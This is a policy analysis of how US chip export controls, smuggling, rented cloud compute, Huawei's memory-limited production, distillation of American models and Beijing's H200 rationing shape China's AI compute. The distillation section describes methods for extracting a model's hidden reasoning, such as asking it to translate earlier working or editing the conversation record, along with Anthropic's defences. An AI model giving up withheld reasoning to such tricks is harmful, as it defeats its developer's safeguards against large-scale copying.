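The share of chip smuggling that is discovered is mostly a guess. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Across that range, the total amount of smuggling implied by the known cases varies eightfold.

Other estimates are similar, but they aren't independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk started with that figure and added an estimate for 2025, and Epoch AI based its model of dealers on the same CNAS work. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after a single criminal case became public.

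Trade statistics are a more independent check. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. It notes that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped to. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

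The 75-fold gap doesn't prove much, because ordinary servers that China may legally buy also pass through other countries. Price is better evidence. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server, and the average jumped in 2026. Servers with licensed H200s would also be expensive, though, so price alone doesn't show that a shipment was illegal. Nanos and colleagues put the value of these servers at $11 billion or more in 2026. Epoch AI found a smaller gap of the same kind for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded sending $0.6 billion.

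The SemiAnalysis figures imply more smuggling than Epoch AI's median, but they cover an additional year. A server draws about 1.3 kilowatts for each H100 and 1.8 for each of the newer Blackwell chips, which are about 2.5 times as fast. So 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.1 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, and about 2 million if all were Blackwells. At the prices in the largest criminal case, $11 billion buys about 600,000 H100e. Adding that to Epoch AI's 660,000 gives nearly 1.3 million by late 2026, which is within the range implied by the SemiAnalysis figures.

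### Rented chips

Rented chips are probably the largest source and certainly the least well measured. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute Chinese firms use, and none would say. It estimated a million H100e by simulating the possible size of known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and adding an allowance for unknown ones. The largest uncertainty is a cluster Oracle runs in Johor, Malaysia, for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

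In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post in the newsletter The Substrate, King (2026) instead estimated upper and lower bounds. For the upper bound, she started with the 20 million H100e that American companies sold from 2022 to 2025. She subtracted chips that went to China, chips that went to companies that don't rent them out, and chips that American AI developers use, which left about 9 million H100e that Chinese companies could in principle have rented. For the lower bound, she added up the rentals that journalists had reported and got 670,000 H100e. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound.

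Before Washington restricted rentals in November 2026, they were forecast to grow from one million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a *South China Morning Post* report. The 2027 figure would have equalled ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese compute.

The delay in sending data between China and the data centre seems to matter little for large training runs on rented chips, though it makes ChinaTalk doubt that the chips are much use for them. The chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, but they can all be in the same building in Malaysia, and the engineers in Beijing only have to send instructions and collect results. The reader who mentioned the government speech raised a more serious obstacle, which is that Chinese law restricts sending users' data abroad.

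### Why memory limits Huawei's output

Huawei would be the obvious replacement for Nvidia if the other sources closed. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together, those chips would have the computing power of only 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia will ship. In Epoch AI's most favourable case for Huawei, the share is 6%.

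China can make many more processors than it can supply with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei's planned output needs at most 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026.

Memory is much scarcer. Before the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. A 910C holds eight stacks, and about a fifth of the chips fail during packaging, so each working chip takes about ten stacks. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used about 7.6 million stacks on 910Bs and 910Cs. The remaining 2.8 million were enough for another 280,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use them up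 in 2026.

The stockpile is also too old for Huawei's best new chip, the Ascend 950DT, which needs faster and denser stacks. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce these in quantity. Huawei therefore designed a second version, the 950PR, around slower memory that CXMT can already supply. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 divide up as follows (the last column multiplies each number of chips by the chip's speed):

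| Chip | Number | Memory | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Chinese HBM supports only about a seventh of Huawei's compute in 2026. Once the HBM stockpile is gone, Huawei's output depends on how fast CXMT expands. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 100,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM could support Huawei chips equivalent to almost a million H100s in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

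This may be too pessimistic, because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which provide two-fifths of Huawei's compute in 2026. Huawei's published plans include no more of them, but the company could change those plans if HBM stays scarce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed Huawei would make four million chips in 2027, far more than Epoch AI expects, and still put its output at only 2% of Nvidia's.

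By 2028, memory is no longer the only serious limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, the arithmetic Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory rises from under three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gap in computing power of nearly 200 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

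The processors will remain slow because the controls also keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the smallest transistors, out of China. Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations, mainly by putting more silicon in each package. It plans to start stacking processors in 2030 and aims to fit as many transistors into a given area by 2031 as the most advanced factories do with a single layer. Nvidia plans to stack its own, denser processors in 2028. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

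However, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 if China's capacity to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, according to Epoch AI. That is still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but several times China's whole stock today.

### Why domestic chips are harder to train on than to run models on

The 880,000 H100e that Huawei makes in 2026 are less useful for training than the same number of H100s, because the total includes the 950PR. Huawei designed this chip for the first stage of answering a user, when the model processes the question, which takes a lot of arithmetic but not much memory speed. Without the 950PR, Huawei's output for the year is about 500,000 H100e.

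Training a model also takes more memory than running it. Running a model takes one or two bytes per parameter. Training with the usual methods takes about 16, because the computer also stores the latest correction to each parameter and a record of earlier ones. To run, a model with 100 billion parameters fits on two or three 950DTs, which have 96 gigabytes each. Training it takes at least 17 of these chips, before counting the memory for the text being processed.

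Chips that run a model can work in small groups, each with a complete copy of the model. A company can send each user to whichever copy is free, and if one group fails, the others keep working. In training, however, one slow link or faulty chip holds up all the other chips.

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by linking many of them together, and plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026. Epoch AI considers linking chips Huawei's most competitive area. Distant chips in such a system share links, though, and these can become congested. Nvidia links only 72 chips in each rack, but any two can exchange data at full speed.

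Software also makes Huawei's chips harder to use for training than for running finished models. Engineers can adapt a finished model to the chips once, but during training they keep changing the design, and each change can expose a new fault. Of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 that Epoch AI examined, more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 shows that a large training run on domestic chips is now possible. Epoch AI expects Huawei's software to improve as more developers use it and report faults, but still considers it years behind Nvidia's.

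Huawei's data centre at Horinger is one of the largest collections of Chinese AI chips, with about a ninth of all the Huawei compute that ChinaTalk counted. It has 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028. The site uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, compared with 1.3 for an actual H100. Its chips are 910Bs and 910Cs, the models that Huawei built with the foreign stockpile.

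### What happens when one source closes

If Washington blocks one source, Chinese companies look for chips elsewhere. What they lose is:

net loss = compute blocked × (1 − share replaced from other sources)

The H20 ban of April to July 2025 is the best natural test. Chinese companies had been buying about 300,000 H20s a quarter, equivalent to roughly 45,000 H100e. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought in at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips during the ban. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. So smuggling brought in about as much computing power as the ban had stopped, although some of those chips would have been smuggled in without the ban.

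The ban did more to reduce memory speed, which matters most for running models. The smuggled chips had only about an eighth of the combined memory speed of the H20s that the ban kept out. So the ban deprived Chinese companies of a lot of capacity to serve users, but may not have reduced their capacity for training.

Closing the rental market would remove far more compute than the H20 ban did, and the other sources could not replace it quickly. Huawei can't expand production much until CXMT does. Smugglers would have to bring in about a million more H100-equivalents, and smuggled chips cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. Licensed H200s could fill the gap, but Beijing has rationed them.

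The November rule has already had some effect. Nanos and colleagues cite Korean reporting that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data centres with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reports that the rule has delayed or cancelled $12.6 billion of cloud business.

It also reports that Chinese developers may respond by training at home and running their models abroad. That would protect training, because rentals below the rule's threshold are still enough for running models. The 128,000 H100e that ChinaTalk estimates for training are a small part of the 1.8 million inside China. But those chips belong to particular companies, and a developer that relies on rented chips, such as Moonshot, would have to persuade one of them to share. Nanos and colleagues point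 out that Chinese companies can also still build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

### How much the controls withhold

Before the controls, Nvidia made a fifth to a quarter of its data-centre sales in China. If Chinese companies had kept buying that share of American AI chips, they would have had 4 to 5 million H100e by the end of 2025. They would also have had Chinese chips, perhaps very few or perhaps all 900,000 they have now. They actually had 2.8 million H100e in total. On these assumptions, the controls deprived Chinese companies of 30% to 50% of the compute they would otherwise have had. With effective compute growing 12- to 50-fold a year, that is a delay of one to four months if the loss fell equally on everyone.

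The loss in 2026 is larger. A fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's output for the year is 4.6 to 5.8 million H100e. Chinese chipmakers will produce about 1.1 million if Huawei's share of their output stays at 80%, and trade figures suggest smuggling will add another 600,000. That leaves a shortfall of 60 to 70%, minus whatever developers gained by renting chips and buying H200s. Beijing is responsible for part of the shortfall, since Washington was willing to license H200s.

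The Substrate used a simulation to forecast that China would acquire a median of about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. (The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip, about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the median is around 800,000 H100e.) It attributed about 60% of this to H200s, 25% to Huawei, and the rest to smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad. These shares don't match its medians for the separate sources, so the total is safer to use. The Substrate expected H200 imports to come close to Washington's cap, but Beijing's rationing made that unlikely. On the other hand, its figure for Huawei works out at about 200,000 H100e, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate.

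The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, compared more extreme cases. It estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute made in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending mostly on how many H200s China wanted. Sales of the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, would reduce it from 31 times to less than four. These estimates cover what the controls could withhold if they worked perfectly, and they leave out rented chips.

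### Two paths to 2030

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, compares two policies Washington might follow. In the first, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips through the big American cloud companies. In the second, it strictly enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium measures the result by dividing the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

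Under the first policy, this ratio peaks at 7 in 2027. Under the second, it doubles from 6 to 12 in the same year. By 2030 it also depends on how quickly China expands its own chip production:

| US compute as a multiple of China's in 2030 | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals and licensed renting | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

In 2027 the difference comes from access to American chips, because Chinese factories can't yet replace them, though they might by 2030. Strict enforcement more than triples the American advantage in computing power if Chinese production grows slowly, but increases it by only about two-thirds if production grows quickly.

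Rhodium expects a policy somewhere between strict enforcement and deals with Beijing, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that tighter controls would speed up Chinese production. If he is right, strict enforcement could lead to a ratio of 5, the same as if Washington made deals with Beijing and Chinese production grew slowly. Until about 2028, though, Huawei's main problem is a shortage of memory, and more orders from Chinese developers would do little to relieve it.

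## Can distillation and better algorithms replace chips?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Yet the best Chinese models have not fallen far behind the American ones. If Chinese developers can get the same results with far less compute, the chips that export controls withhold matter less than the gap in spending suggests.

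Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute might keep up. It could invent better methods faster than its rivals, copy their methods, or train on their models' outputs. These can close the gap only if they help the smaller developer more than the larger ones. If a new method doubles everyone's efficiency, for example, the gap is still tenfold.

### Inventing and copying methods

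DeepSeek is the usual example of a small developer that has better ideas than larger ones. Its researchers devised multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model must keep in memory about the text so far. They also devised GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores a model's attempts at a problem against one another, which removes the need for a second model to judge them. A developer with few chips has good reason to risk trying ideas like these. A leading developer may prefer methods it already trusts, because its training runs cost many times more and it loses more if a new idea fails.

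Epoch AI doubts that this gives small developers an overall advantage. Testing ideas takes a lot of compute, and the leading developers pay better. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, also produced many of the field's most important advances, including modern transformer language models and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

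Copying a model is easier than inventing one. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a rival model. It scored about 80 on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half the compute.

Reasoning models are the best evidence for the view that chips matter little. OpenAI announced the first one, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. If the guess is right, DeepSeek matched o1 on at least some tests with a tenth of the compute. But Epoch AI thinks that reasoning improved efficiency much more than most innovations do, and every developer was trying to work out how to build reasoning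 models at the time.

Copying also works in both directions. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, American researchers read them, and staff move both ways. Economists who study such spillovers have found that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3%. Market value doesn't measure compute efficiency, but an effect of that size does not suggest that copying could make up for a tenfold shortage. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy everything they needed.

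### Why efficiency also helps the leader

Reports that a Chinese company has matched an American model at a fraction of the cost often leave out the date of the American model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the date matters. They write the performance p that a developer gets from spending i dollars on training as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

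Here f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, as chips get cheaper and methods get better.

Each improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper (the access effect) and lets a given budget buy a better model (the performance effect). As an example of the access effect, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The access effect brings older capabilities within followers' reach, while the performance effect lets leaders reach new ones.

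Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 10, and training efficiency triples every year for both. After a little over two years, the follower can use its 10 units to train the model that took the leader 100 at the start. But the leader's 100 units are now equivalent to 1,000 at the start, so it is still ahead by a factor of ten. The shortage of chips holds the follower back as much as before.

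The leaders' advantage may grow, because they have raised their spending faster than others and now keep their methods secret. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4.

The advantage shrinks on tasks where performance can't improve much further. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds little and followers catch up. Many commercial uses may be similar. A company that wants a model to sort invoices may not care whether its supplier is a year behind the frontier. Pilz and colleagues point out that competition can instead increase the advantage. In financial trading, for example, a firm with a slightly better model can take most of the profit.

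### Did the shortage make Chinese developers efficient?

Some critics argue that the controls backfired because developers who could not buy enough chips learned to do more with the ones they had. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and running them on small devices. Chinese programmers also used open code for language models more around major US policy announcements. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China, compared with 0.012 for American ones.

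Jin and colleagues describe these patterns as associations. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the 2022 controls and prompted developers everywhere to build and adapt language models, so the timing is weak evidence that the controls caused the shift. Work on most of the topics Jin and colleagues list also does more to reduce the cost of adapting or running a model than the cost of training a new one from scratch.

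If the controls had deprived Chinese companies of 30 to 50% of their compute by the end of 2025, scarcity would need to have made their methods 1.4 to 2 times as efficient to offset the loss. That is possible in a field where efficiency improves several-fold a year. Offsetting a loss of 60 to 70%, the estimated shortfall in new supply for 2026, would require making them 2.5 to 3.3 times as efficient.

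Only improvements that would not have happened otherwise count towards these factors. A company with plenty of chips also wants efficient methods, because they let it train a better model or serve more users. DeepSeek might well have invented multi-head latent attention even with twice as many chips, which would also have let it test more ideas.

Chinese companies do not behave as if the shortage helps them. They pay up to twice the normal price for smuggled chips, and DeepSeek, the standard example of efficiency under scarcity, has been raising money to buy compute. Even if scarcity did speed up Chinese research, the capability lag would shrink only to the extent that American developers did not adopt the same methods.

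### How distillation works

Training on a rival's outputs helps a developer that is behind much more than the one in front. Strictly speaking, distillation means training a "student" model to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model gives to every possible next word. A customer usually sees only the teacher's text and has to train on that, which the industry also calls distillation.

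The developer first writes many prompts in an area where its own model is weak, such as fixing bugs in software. It sends them to the teacher, stores the answers, and throws out the bad ones, which it can find in the case of code by running each program. It then trains the student to predict the teacher's answers word by word, as in ordinary training. The student has to be a competent language model already, so somebody must have paid to pre-train it.

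Distillation can use a small number of examples. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to use the result of one expensive query many times.

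Distillers especially want the teacher's reasoning, the working it writes out before it answers. Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which Anthropic trained students on both versions. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Distillers have therefore tried to trick Claude into revealing its reasoning, for example by asking it to translate its earlier working into another language.

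A teacher model can also grade answers and create practice tasks. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and other developers use such models to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. This work runs on the American company's chips, so the Chinese developer is in effect renting American compute by the answer. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres does not stop this.

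Distilled models that are smaller than their teachers tend to lose factual knowledge, and every distilled model still needs chips to serve its users. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's point that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own before it can reason well across many kinds of task. A developer that only distils is also unlikely to build a model much better than the teacher.

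### How much compute distillation saves

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models based on Qwen2.5. The table gives their scores on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (easier mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The compute column gives estimates based on six FLOP per parameter per token and the published training set sizes, which were 14.8 trillion tokens for R1's base model and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5.

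| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training compute relative to R1 | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | about 1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | about ½ | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | about ¼ | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | about 1/20 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

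How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. The smallest student does well on MATH but gets only 34% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. Epoch AI found that ordinary models used several times as much pre-training compute as the students to reach the same scores on GPQA, and at least 100 times as much on MATH. R1's score on MATH is close to the maximum, which probably explains part of the difference.

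The evidence on broad ability is thinner. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its method, so sixfold is an upper bound on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini versions do considerably worse on some tests. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can save several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of skills.

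Even a several-fold reduction in the compute a developer needs can shorten its delay substantially. If a developer has 1/k of the compute it needs, distillation reduces that need by a factor of s, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the delay is ln(k/s) / ln g years. With a tenth of the compute and 50-fold annual growth, the delay is about seven months without distillation, less than four with a threefold reduction, and about two with a fivefold reduction. These figures are optimistic because the developer also has to wait for the teacher model's release, collect its answers and train on them.

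Test scores may overstate how good a distilled model is. Epoch AI warns that distilled models are more likely to do well on particular tests than in general use. If so, a capability lag measured by tests would look shorter than it is.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange over 16 million messages with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

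Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported far more. The table's counts come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Because the periods differ in length, the daily rates are a fairer comparison than the totals.

| Developer | Suspected exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
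| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These message counts are weak evidence of how much the student models improved. They also come from a company that competes with these developers and supports export controls. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American accusations "groundless and legally unsound".

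In a joint advisory published in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI make a stronger claim than the counts alone support, calling distillation the "critical core" of how six Chinese companies develop models. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and do not estimate how much of the companies' progress distillation explains. They also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after the original R1. Those entries can be correct only if they refer to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

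An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These documents show that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialists to prepare the data. Much of this work is meant to produce small, cheap models for particular tasks, so it is better evidence that distillation is common than that it brought China close to the frontier.

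The timing only partly fits the official's claim. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP, shows the gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index falling from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rising to about 9 by November 2025. The three agencies trace the campaigns back to "at least late 2024", which is late to explain a narrowing that ended by January 2025, unless a lot of earlier copying went undetected.

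Moonshot's Kimi K3 better supports the official's view. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and Kimi K3 scored 158 on the same index, compared with 163 for Fable 5. But SCSP accepts that test scores alone cannot show how much of the gains came from distillation and how much from China's own engineering.

### Safeguards and chip controls

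If Chinese developers can use borrowed outputs in place of chips, the effect of the chip controls depends partly on how well American companies protect their models. Suppose that a developer reaches a given level two months late with half the compute it needs, and seven months late with a tenth. Suppose also that it could get there in four months by distilling, and that it takes whichever way is faster:

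| Developer's compute | Delay if it can distil | Delay if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what it needs | 2 months | 2 months |
| A tenth of what it needs | 4 months | 7 months |

Cutting the developer's compute from a half to a tenth delays it by two months if it can distil and five if it can't. Blocking distillation causes no delay when the developer has half the compute, but delays it by three months when it has a tenth. Each policy therefore has a larger effect when the other is in place. The record since 2022 may understate what the controls could do, because for most of that time distillers faced weaker defences than they do now.

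Anthropic argues that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation as well. This is true of building the student model, but much less true of training it on the teacher's outputs. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, and training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text would take 1,000 H100s about 13 hours. The student's pre-training and reinforcement learning take far more compute, so a developer with very few chips would have trouble making good use of a teacher. It could, however, start from an open model that another company had already pre-trained, as the Shanghai researchers did.

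American companies can make distillation much harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new measures have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. According to 许, distillers had extracted reasoning by editing the record of a conversation, which new accounts can no longer do with some models. Separate software detects and blocks extraction attempts, and Anthropic now charges for many of the blocked requests. It has also closed tens of thousands of accounts.

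A cut of that size could still leave a useful number of tokens. Lambert roughly guesses 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would put Alibaba's 151 million exchanges at about 1.5 trillion tokens. If one to ten per cent remained, that would be 15 to 150 billion, and DeepSeek needed only about four billion to distil R1 into its smaller models. The comparison is loose because the cut may mainly remove the reasoning that distillers value most.

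Distillers can also switch to a model with weaker protection, so one company's safeguards achieve little if a comparable model is easier to copy. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenAI, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download. Companies could keep their best models private or sell them only to selected customers, but they would lose revenue. Distillers are paying customers, and Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of their traffic.

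Anthropic announced its results five weeks before the rule on renting chips abroad took effect. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to separate the effect of losing rented chips from the effect of reduced access to other models' outputs. A developer that loses its rented chips will need those outputs more, just as they become harder to get.

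## Do Beijing's policy, money and aims set the pace instead?

In 2026 Washington cleared hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips for sale to Chinese companies that wanted them, but the Chinese government kept most of them out. American controls can't explain the absence of those chips. Other factors might also delay Chinese models. Chinese companies invest less than American ones, Beijing may care more about using AI than about leading in it, and electricity or researchers could be scarce. In each case, the test is whether a developer with more chips would have trained its models sooner or better.

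### The H200 episode

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), issued on 13 January, also opened the way for AMD's comparable MI325X. Six weeks later, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

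Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By mid-May the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. But none had arrived, because the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Approves NVIDIA H200 Sales to 10 Chinese Firms* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that month that the company did not know whether China would allow any imports.

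Beijing relented slightly in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The government had not settled on a total, but it might be under 200,000. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) adds that this was less than half of what the companies had requested early in the year. The companies could use the chips only for training on public data and were to use Chinese processors for inference.

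By 19 August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips, and a few other companies expected similar shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was approving orders one at a time. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that companies had to keep most of the chips the United States allowed them to buy outside the mainland.

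In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border. Engineers in Beijing can use chips there over the network, but the territory has only about 581 megawatts of data-centre capacity, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, awaiting permission to cross the border, two people told Reuters in a report carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If an H200 server needs as much power per chip as an H100 server, running them all would take about 780 megawatts, more than the territory's entire data-centre capacity.

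On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She did not say why, or whether it would start again. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, that is 60,000 to 80,000 chips. This total fits the reports that several large companies got about 10,000 each, and suggests that Nvidia had not yet sold most of the stock in Hong Kong.

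### Whose limit was binding?

The number of H200s that reach Chinese developers depends on the lowest of three numbers:

chips delivered = the smallest of (chips ordered, chips Washington licenses, chips Beijing admits)

The American numbers became public two days after Kress spoke, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). They cover licences from December 2025 to May 2026 and include AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's:

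| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Sellers asked Washington for permission to ship | 3.4 million |
| Washington approved | 879,000 |
| Beijing's reported limit in July | under 200,000 |
| ByteDance and Tencent had received by August | about 20,000 |

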